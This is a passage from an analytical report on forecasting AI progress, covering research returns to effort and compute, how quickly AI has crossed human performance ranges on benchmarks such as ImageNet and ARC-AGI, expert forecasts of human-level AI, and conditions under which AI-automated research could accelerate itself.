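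The efficiency and staffing data also cover different years. Estimates of training efficiency mostly cover 2012 to 2023, though Tadepalli's main estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. Counts of company staff begin in late 2022. If efficiency grew more slowly before the hiring boom than during it, dividing the earlier efficiency growth by the later effort growth underestimates r.

### Separating ideas from computing power

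AI researchers test ideas by training models, so their output depends on how much computing power they have as well as how many of them there are. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year, and its staff grew at about 0.85. If we count only staff as effort, OpenAI's data give an r of about 1.3, because this attributes the gains from extra computing power to the researchers. Counting both inputs lowers r to 0.96.

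Even the 0.96 figure is the return on doubling both researchers and computing power. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power makes up about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If that share also measures its contribution to research, doubling the number of researchers with no extra chips would yield only 0.32 doublings of efficiency, a gain of about 25 percent. The same calculation reduces their estimate of 1.89 to 0.63.

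The two-thirds share for computing is a guess. OpenAI's 2024 budget showed $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, or 59 percent for computing. Ho and Whitfill put the share at about 75 percent after counting only research staff and adding company stock and a broader set of research costs. The choice of share barely affects the return on both inputs together, which stays between 0.93 and 0.99 because both grew quickly, but it changes the return on researchers alone from 0.40 to 0.23.

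Any fixed share assigned to chips may be too high or too low. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether researchers can make up for scarce computing power. When they counted all research computing power, researchers and chips seemed to be good substitutes, but when they assumed that the important experiments have to be as large as the latest models, more researchers could not make up for a lack of chips at all. Davidson notes in an online comment that companies cannot run more of those large experiments, because the latest models have grown along with the supply of chips. If only large experiments matter, the growth of computing power has helped research less than the raw figures suggest.

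Larger training runs can also make algorithms look better without anyone improving them. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained old language model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the size of the largest models. According to Tadepalli, the researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, while those that help equally at every size contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

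Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show why this matters. The usual method calculates algorithmic quality, A, by dividing capability by the computing power used in training, T, which is correct if capability equals A times T. Suppose instead that capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 100. Doubling T to 20 raises capability to 400. Under the usual method, efficiency appears to double from 10 (100 divided by 10) to 20 (400 divided by 20), although the algorithms have not changed. Doubling A instead, with T still at 10, would have left capability at 100.

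Real models are not so extreme, but the effect on r could still be large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and 1.5 for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that these rates give an r of 0.83 for the largest models and 0.37 for small ones. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) represents algorithmic progress with a single number, which its documentation lists as a limitation because improvements may vary with scale.

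Davidson gives a related reason to lower r. Each increase in computing power let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new scale. Nobody had searched for these before, so researchers may have kept finding easy improvements, which would run out if the supply of chips were fixed.

One reply to both arguments is that researchers may have found algorithms for large training runs because the runs were getting larger, and had little reason to look for anything else. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a long shortage of chips would push researchers towards methods that make better use of small runs, as it already does to some extent in universities. The history of AI provides no test of this, because the leading companies have never gone long without getting more computing power.

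### Data that would narrow the range

Tadepalli's figures suggest that measuring efficiency better would do the most to narrow the estimate of r. If efficiency's growth rate were certain to be 0.92, the range for r would shrink from 0.45–2.52 to about 0.8–1.4. Knowing staff growth exactly would only narrow it to about 0.5–2.3. Companies could supply much of the missing data by publishing the computing power they used to train each model since 2024. Comparing old and new methods at several sizes would also show how much of the gain depends on scale.

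To measure effort, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report researchers separately from engineers, and junior staff separately from senior staff. They also ask how much each company spends on experiments and on running AI systems for research, and how both amounts have changed. A company could instead publish its total research spending along with its own index of research prices, which it would need because computing power is getting much cheaper while salaries are not. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures to officials and outside auditors.

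Better records still would not separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of more chips, because companies usually increase both at once. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how many improvements they find. Testing whether those improvements work in the largest models would require a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the human researchers with AI systems to reduce the cost. Their cheapest proposal is to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

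## How fast AI has passed average human scores, test by test

Measures of research returns show how quickly the resources needed for a given level of AI performance shrink, but not how that level compares with human performance. Researchers make that comparison by giving people and AI the same test. If a test has scores for both average people and experts, they can measure how long AI took to get from one to the other. Few tests have both scores, and the people used to set the average are often not typical of the general population.

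### Who counts as an average human

*VISTA* (2026), a paper on AI systems that solve visual puzzles and games, takes its human scores for three tests from three different groups. The groups were 486 members of the public, 106 paid volunteers recruited through the study website Prolific, and 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree.

How researchers combine people's scores matters as much as which people they test. In *ARCANA* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, people solved 69 percent of the tasks on average, but 96 percent of the tasks were each solved by at least two people. An AI system that scored 80 percent would beat the average participant but lose to the group. Some of the gap comes from differences in what people know. One task relied on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of the six people who tried the task knew.

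### ImageNet and StarCraft

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known test, a person or program names five possible categories for each picture and scores a point if one is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses two human levels. Five untrained people had a median score of 81 percent, and the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred pictures scored 94.9 percent. A neural network called AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012 with 84.7 percent, and another network passed the trained level in 2015 with 95.5 percent. AI Impacts counts from an early image classifier of 1998, so AI took 14 years to pass the untrained level and three more to pass the trained level.

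The untrained level is uncertain because the five people tested were AI Impacts researchers and their friends, and they had no time limit. Their scores ranged from 74 to 89 percent, and the best of them scored higher than AlexNet would have. The trained level is also disputable. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an online project that set out to answer AI Impacts' question about crossing times, treats the same annotator's score as average human performance. By that standard, AI reached the average in 2015 and became superhuman in 2017, when programs made about half as many errors as the annotator.

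The early results would have been a poor basis for a forecast. The winner of the annual ImageNet contest made errors on 28.2 percent of pictures in 2010 and about 26 percent in 2011. At that pace, programs would have matched the trained annotator in about 2021. AlexNet then cut the error rate to 15.3 percent in 2012, and at that new pace the match would have come in 2013. It came in 2015, about six years before the first forecast date and two years after the second.

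StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, took much longer. Korzekwa (2020) believes that programmers could write a bot to beat a newcomer as soon as the game's 1998 edition came out, though he relies on private conversations with bot writers. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional known as MaNa, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that AI took about 21 years to cross that range. Fortune (2019) reported that by October 2019 AlphaStar could beat 99.8 percent of human players. It must have passed the average player at some point, but neither history gives a date. The early bots also played the original game, while AlphaStar played its sequel. Korzekwa adds that AlphaStar does less well relative to people if it cannot give commands faster than a human.

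Other games took decades as well. Programs for English draughts took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts (2020), about as long as in Go and less than in chess. Poker is one of the few games with a date for when a program reached roughly the level of an average player. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* lists a "better than average" program for limit hold'em (a form of poker with fixed bet sizes) in 1997 and an unbeatable one in 2015, 18 years later.

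At the other extreme, programs that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs started just below expert level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (2018). They still took about ten years to reach expert level.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI tests have more careful human baselines than most. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which requires no language or specialist knowledge.

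In *H-ARC* (2024), 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64 percent on the harder public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent. The best program scored 20 percent in 2020 and about 34 percent in early 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88 percent at $20,000 per task. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98 percent at 52 cents per task, a result verified by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. AI went from passing the human average to matching those two people in a little over a year.

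The date of the first crossing depends on how much one is prepared to spend. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released to the public scored 53 percent, below the online average. (The comparison is rough, because the private tasks were generally harder than the public ones.)

The 2024 jump was not foreseeable from earlier returns on computing power. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings, while the record rose by 14 points. At roughly one point per doubling, reaching the human average of 64 percent would have taken another 28 doublings, or several hundred million times as much computing power. This ratio is crude, since programs that searched through combinations of hand-written rules dominated the contest for much of that period. But a forecaster in early 2024 had little other evidence, and AI passed the average within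 the year. The jump came from letting models reason at length about each task, or adjust themselves to it, before answering.

ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation launched in March 2025, uses the same kind of puzzle with more rules and steps. Chollet and colleagues paid 407 members of the public to try candidate tasks. Participants' jobs, technical experience and self-rated skill at puzzles were not clearly related to how well they did.

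The paper supports several figures for the human average on this test, which people usually quote as 60 percent. Participants solved 62 percent of everything they attempted, including tasks that the foundation later dropped. On the tasks it kept, they succeeded in 66 percent of attempts, or 75 percent when averaged by task. The last two figures can differ when more people try the harder tasks. Suppose two people try an easy task and both solve it, while eight try a hard one and four solve it. Six of the ten attempts succeed, or 60 percent, but the average of the two tasks' success rates is 75 percent.

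The best AI score rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 72.9 percent in February 2026, which is above all of these averages except the last. The choice of average hardly affects the date when AI passes it, because at a steady rate of improvement between those two scores, going from 60 to 75 percent would take only two months.

Extrapolating from earlier ARC-AGI-2 scores would have greatly underestimated how fast AI improved. The program that won the 2020 contest scored 1.6 percent when the foundation ran it on the new test, and o3 scored 3.0 percent in 2025. At that rate AI would have needed about 200 years to reach 60 percent, but it took nine months. Chollet and colleagues had warned that scores below 5 percent are mostly noise. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, winning programs had climbed from 17 to 56 percent between 2020 and 2024, so AI had been improving at a level too low for ARC-AGI-2 to detect.

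### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The third version replaces puzzles with small games that have no instructions. A player must find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people finished.

The score depends on the number of actions. For each level of a game, the human baseline is the middle result among the people who completed that level, and the score is:

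level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

An AI system scores 100 percent on a level if it needs the same number of actions as the baseline, 25 percent if it needs twice as many, and 4 percent if it needs five times as many. Later levels count for more, so anyone who fails the last level of a five-level game can score at most two-thirds.

A score of 100 percent is well above the average participant's, because the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level, and they would lose many points under these rules. momom2, a forum user who read the whole paper, complains that the scoring guarantees high human scores and punishes anything slightly worse, making the test nearly a yes-or-no measure of matching the best humans. That overstates the standard, since the baseline is the middle finisher, not the fastest. But squaring does make early progress look small and later progress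 look sudden.

No leading model scored above 0.5 percent when the test launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent by late July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September. At the pace of March to July, the score would have been about 40 percent by then.

All of those scores come from similar, deliberately plain test conditions. A model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. In the foundation's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent with that harness and, in one set of runs, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

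The harness can affect a model's score more than its reasoning setting does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", far more than it scored in the Standard harness at the maximum setting. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that the same two memory features could triple a model's score.

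A harness that makes a model rely on its notes puts it at a disadvantage to human players, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But a common harness is better for comparing companies' models with one another. Either way, Astra, at 62.7 percent, may already be better than the average participant, who would score well below 100.

### Computer use, mathematics and persuasion

OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether an AI system can use ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Computer science students completed about 72 percent of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12 percent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75 percent for GPT-5.4 on a revised version of the test. The students had not seen the tasks before, but they were probably better with computers than most people, so AI may have passed the average person's score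 earlier.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the best school-age mathematicians in each country. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 problems, one point short of a gold medal. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. An average adult would probably score close to zero, so we can use olympiad results to date when AI reached expert level but not when it passed the average person.

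On MATH, an easier collection of competition problems that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40 percent, and a three-time olympiad gold medallist scored 90 percent. Google's Minerva reached 50 percent in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached 95 percent in September 2024. AI therefore took about two years to go from passing the student's score to passing the medallist's, though each score comes from one person and the student is hardly average. By July 2026, OpenAI was crediting GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem about networks, a result that can't be compared with human contest scores.

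AI also seems to have taken about two years to go from out-persuading ordinary people to out-persuading experts. Salvi and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 changed opponents' minds in online debates more often than human participants did when it had a few personal details about those opponents. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI may have reached either level before anyone tested it. The tasks also differed, since winning an argument and getting someone to give money take different skills.

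### Physical tasks

Robots have progressed more slowly at work that requires skilled hands. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rated them below humans in dexterity except at specific jobs, but rated programs superhuman at poker and usually superhuman at classifying images. More recently, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate.

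A 96 percent success rate is impressive for a real factory, but the report includes no human success rate or speed for comparison. At that rate, a robot that handles 1,000 parts makes about 40 mistakes. It would be easy to measure whether an average worker makes more, but without that measurement nobody can say where the robot falls in the human range.

### Why the crossing times differ

| Task | AI reached beginner level | AI reached average level | AI reached expert level | Source of the human levels |
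|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2012 | disputed | 2015 | Five volunteers, one trained annotator |
| StarCraft | about 1998 | unknown | 2018 | Bot programmers' impressions, one professional |
| Limit hold'em poker | unknown | by 1997 | 2015 | Mostly professional players |
| ARC-AGI-1 | unknown | December 2024 | early 2026 | Online participants, two testers |
| ARC-AGI-2 | unknown | by February 2026 | no expert baseline | 407 members of the public |
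| ARC-AGI-3 | unknown | by September 2026 | no expert baseline | Members of the public who finished each level |
| Computer use | unknown | by March 2026 | no expert baseline | Computer science students |
| Mathematical olympiad | no baseline | no baseline | July 2025 | Gold medallists |
| Persuasion | unknown | by 2024 | by June 2026 | Online participants, champions and canvassers |
| Manual dexterity | some specific jobs | not in general | not in general | No common test |

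The human range is much wider in some tasks than in others. A StarCraft professional has practised for years and would beat a newcomer every time. Nobody trains for years to label ImageNet pictures, and the annotator who supplied the expert score had practised on only a few hundred of them. AI Impacts admits that we do not know how well a talented person could do with serious training. If the expert score had come from such a person, AI might have taken years longer to cross the human range than the three it took.

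How long AI takes to cross the range of human performance also depends on where it stands when a new method arrives. Programs passed beginners on ImageNet in the first year that deep neural networks won the contest, so the whole crossing fell within a period of fast progress. Poker programs were already better than the average player in 1997, long before researchers had the methods that made them unbeatable, so their crossing includes years of slow work. A forecaster who knows the width of the human range still has to guess whether a new method will arrive while AI is inside it.

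Companies pay to automate some tasks long before others. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and a computer can check their answers exactly. Collecting the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive, so the foundation expects companies to start where the work will pay for itself. This approach works well for mathematics and programming but poorly for handling objects, because a robot has to try things in the real world or in a simulation good enough to replace it.

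Finally, the recent tests are a biased sample. Designers want tests that current AI fails but might soon make some progress on, and when AI does well they write new ones. Three versions of ARC-AGI appeared between 2019 and 2026, and their designers chose tasks that untrained people could solve, which leaves little room between average and excellent human scores. A task that AI will fail for the next 40 years would be of little use as a benchmark, so short crossings are bound to be over-represented among tests from the 2020s.

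### Whether anyone knows the effort behind each result

The effort behind the gains is unknown for nearly all of these tests, because the developers of the leading models spend on many abilities at once and do not publish how much of that spending helped with a particular test. Figures for prize money are easier to find. The ARC-AGI-1 contests had offered a total of $20,000 by the end of 2020 and $1.32 million by the end of 2024, or about six doublings. The winning score rose from 20 to 53.5 percent, or about 5.5 percentage points per doubling of the total prize money.

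That ratio would not have helped predict o3's score. At the same rate, reaching o3's 76 percent would have taken about $21 million more in prizes, but OpenAI reached it within weeks of the 2024 contest without competing for the prize. The ratio also leaves out teams' time and computing costs, and 1,430 teams entered in 2024.

The costs listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* cover only running the test. Astra's score of 62.7 percent cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games, while human participants received about $13 per game before bonuses. These figures are useful for deciding whether to hire a person or use a model, but they don't include what OpenAI spent on making Astra good at such games.

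Some of that spending may have gone into practice for the test. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 an ARC-AGI-2 task as plain numbers, the model referred to the correct colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. The paper describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions. A high score would then partly reflect that practice, and a forecaster who assumed the same return on spending for an unfamiliar task would overestimate the gain.

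### Forecasts of human-level AI

Forecasters who relied on judgement have often predicted that AI would succeed at mental tasks later than it did. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the median forecast was that AI would beat the best StarCraft players in about six years. AlphaStar beat a leading professional two years after the survey.

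The same researchers gave a similar date for a robot that could fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. In 2024, two years after that date, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot folding clothes, but it was much slower than a person. Moving all such forecasts earlier would not fix them, because the researchers' date for the game was too late but their date for laundry was too early.

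Most forecasts of "human-level" AI concern something far beyond an average person. AI Impacts' 2023 survey defined it as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2,778 researchers surveyed gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey. The equivalent date for automating every occupation was 2116. A job is roughly a collection of tasks, so the 69-year difference suggests that the answers depend heavily on how people interpret the question.

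FRI set a similarly high bar in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert predicted 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In another report that year, FRI noted that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

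In July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected the first "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first "general" AI in October 2032. The weaker standard includes scoring as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, which is above average but far from the best. The stronger standard includes assembling a complicated model car, so it also depends on robotics. The four years between the two dates are the closest thing in these forecasts to an estimate of how long AI will take to go from ordinary to exceptional ability, but much of that time may be needed just to develop better robot hands.

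## When AI systems do the AI research themselves

Until recently, people did almost all AI research, and companies chose how fast to expand it by hiring staff and buying chips. A forecaster could therefore estimate the growth of effort separately from the progress it would produce. This no longer works once AI systems do part of the research, because each improvement in AI adds to the effort available for the next one.

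When AI systems do the research, predictions based on the past ratio of efficiency gains to research effort can be wrong for two reasons. Suppose that efficiency has doubled every time research effort doubled, and that companies doubled their effort once a year. If the number of AI workers grows faster than companies could hire people, progress speeds up even though the ratio stays the same. The ratio may also change, because AI systems may be better or worse than people at finding improvements.

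In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that automating research would not be enough to cause one. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, progress will slow down even with no people involved. They use the term self-sustaining acceleration for progress that keeps speeding up without more human researchers or computing hardware.

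### Whether history is any guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, thinks it is a mistake to extend old trends into a period when the researchers themselves change. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking Ray Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's law that showed a $1,000 computer matching a human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all at the same steady pace. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the law going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so engineers who think much faster should improve them faster.

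Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a deliberately naive calculation. If human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, AI engineers running on those computers would need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third. Any number of doublings would take less than 36 months in total. He did not believe this figure, but he thought progress would be faster than the old trend.

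Yudkowsky drew on the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a pattern in past behaviour may not hold once the conditions that produced it change. Economists had observed, for example, that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit this by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect it, and the relationship shifted. In Yudkowsky's view, Moore's law reflects how fast human engineers overcame the difficulties of making chips, but a forecaster would need to know the difficulties themselves.

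Robin Hanson defended the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases and ignoring the details of the present one. People who plan a project in detail tend to underestimate how long it will take, and their estimates improve if they ask how long the last one took. Hanson distrusted new theories about distant events unless those theories had already worked on familiar events.

Robin Hanson's main example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of almost everyone else. But the tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued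 that this happened because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, which a small team cannot supply.

Yudkowsky attributed the difference mainly to how quickly and directly a team can use its output in its own work. Engelbart's tools didn't change his engineers' brains, whereas an AI system might improve the thing that does the thinking. He also complained that everyone who takes the outside view chooses different past cases. Hanson compared AI with the arrival of farming and industry, Kurzweil compared it with Moore's law, and another writer compared it with failed prophecies of a new world.

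Neither Yudkowsky's argument nor Hanson's numbers are enough to forecast how fast AI will improve. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to expect an old trend to break, but he conceded that it gave only "vague qualitative predictions". Hanson based his numbers on a few economic changes in the distant past.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who also debated Yudkowsky, expected the change to be easier to follow. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that AI systems will be mediocre at improving AI before they are excellent at it. Companies will use the mediocre systems, so progress should speed up gradually. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even the four-year doubling would be far faster than any recorded growth in world output, but forecasters would have time to measure the new returns and correct their estimates.

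### Reasons to expect the loop to fade

Benthall doubts that an AI system could improve itself very far just by rewriting its own program. He concentrates on prediction, which most other skills require, and lists four ways to get better at it. A system could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are free of error. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way of choosing them without evidence. It could also get better data, which requires contact with the outside world. He concludes that hardware and data would limit an AI system more than its intelligence would.

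Those limits are real, but Benthall does not estimate how close AI systems are to them. He published the argument in 2017, and the training needed to match GPT-2 has since fallen 700-fold, so there was evidently plenty of room left for improvement.

Each of his two versions of Bostrom's equation corresponds to a value of r, the returns to research effort, if research effort grows in proportion to the quality of the AI and doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress. Constant recalcitrance, which gives exponential growth, corresponds to an r of 1. Recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence, which gives linear growth, corresponds to an r of 0.5. Most published estimates of r are closer to 1 than to 0.5, although some of their ranges extend below 0.5.

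In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that AI could rapidly improve itself. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and hardware has physical limits. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in fields such as chess. This last argument is weaker than the others, because a linear rise in chess ratings (Elo) means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Research on chips, crops and medicines strongly supports his claim that good ideas become harder to find, but an AI workforce might grow fast enough to compensate.

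### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues turn that question into a calculation. They follow an improvement in algorithms around a loop and multiply three numbers:

returns to research effort × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

The first number is r, and the other two are elasticities. Suppose r is 1 and a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 6.5 percent. If each 1 percent gain in capability raises research effort by 0.1 percent, effort rises by 0.65 percent, which eventually raises efficiency by another 0.65 percent. That is less than the original 1 percent, so the loop weakens. If each 1 percent gain in capability raised effort by 0.2 percent instead, the further efficiency gain would be 1.3 percent and the loop would strengthen.

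The values of 1 and 6.5 are their rough estimates. With those values, the middle number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Because they define capability as the exponential of the ECI, one more ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

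They have almost no direct evidence on the middle number, the productivity gain per point, so they estimate it from staff surveys. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over the whole period.

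Even 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure also describes only the staff's own work, and research needs computing power too. If people's work accounts for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies the total by only about 1.6, which works out to 3 percent per point.

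The threshold is less certain than a single figure suggests, because it depends on r.

| Value of r | Source of the value | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Low end of Tadepalli's range | 34 percent |
| 0.83 | Stockfish | 19 percent |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15 percent |
| 1.89 | Ho and Whitfill, language models | 8 percent |

With the last value, a gain of 9 percent would be enough. The recent gain per point could also be higher than the average over all 16 points. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 17 percent per point, above the threshold of 15. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure probably is rising, since GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did.

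They also suggest estimating the middle number from spending. It should equal the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems, multiplied by a number for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates of this multiplier from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI to meet the condition, while at 0.15 even the whole budget would not quite be enough. The share spent on running AI was probably small until coding agents became common.

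Acceleration could still stop after the condition had been met once. Suppose that two parts of training each use half the computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that part's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

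Progress could also accelerate in only some areas. AI systems might become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as fast at work that is harder to judge. A forecaster who saw AI research speed up therefore could not assume that AI would soon surpass people at managing a hospital.

The calculation leaves out money, which creates another feedback loop. Better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on more chips, which they can use to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening, but making and installing chips takes longer than updating software.

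### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

A single measure of research effort implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that a large enough group of first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power.

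However efficient AI becomes, the tasks it cannot do limit how much it can speed up research. Suppose AI can do half the tasks in a research project, people must do the rest, and the project needs both in fixed proportions. Even unlimited free AI labour would only double the researchers' output, by letting them spend all their time on their half. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, output could rise at most tenfold. Tadepalli's central case allows more of one task to make up partly for less of another, which raises the two limits to about 6 times and 370 times, but output still cannot rise beyond those limits until AI learns more tasks.

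Capability cannot make up for a lack of efficiency either. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and its computers can do the work of another 1,000. Teaching the AI more tasks spreads the same computing power more thinly, so total effort cannot exceed the equivalent of 2,000 people. Efficiency gains allow the company to run more AI researchers on the same chips.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both must be above 1. The return on efficiency is his estimate of r, 1.07. The return on capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. He estimates it from METR's time horizons:

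1. The 50 percent time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year in natural logarithms.
2. About 46 percent of that growth came from software and the rest from more computing power. This leaves 0.89.
3. In METR's tests, long tasks become rarer at a rate that lets each doubling of the horizon automate about 60 percent of the remaining work. Multiplying by the corresponding exponent, 1.31, gives 1.16, the rate at which the share left to people shrinks.
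4. Dividing by 0.39 allows for how far tasks can replace one another, and gives about 3.0.
5. Dividing by the growth of research staff, 0.86, gives a return of about 3.5.

By these figures, capability is improving much faster than required and efficiency only just fast enough. The capability figure is less certain because the task lengths come from 96 tasks that METR uses to test models, and real AI research may contain far more long projects. Tadepalli also assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, although models still fail at some short tasks. His 95 percent interval for the return on capability runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

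To combine the uncertainties, he had a computer pick values for six inputs at random from plausible ranges and check both conditions, 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49 percent |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37 percent |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7 percent |
| Neither holds | 7 percent |

Tadepalli explicitly rejects reading the first row as a 49 percent chance of an intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share. The two conditions never held together in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but they did in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest growth. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and the possibility that AI takes over research completely.

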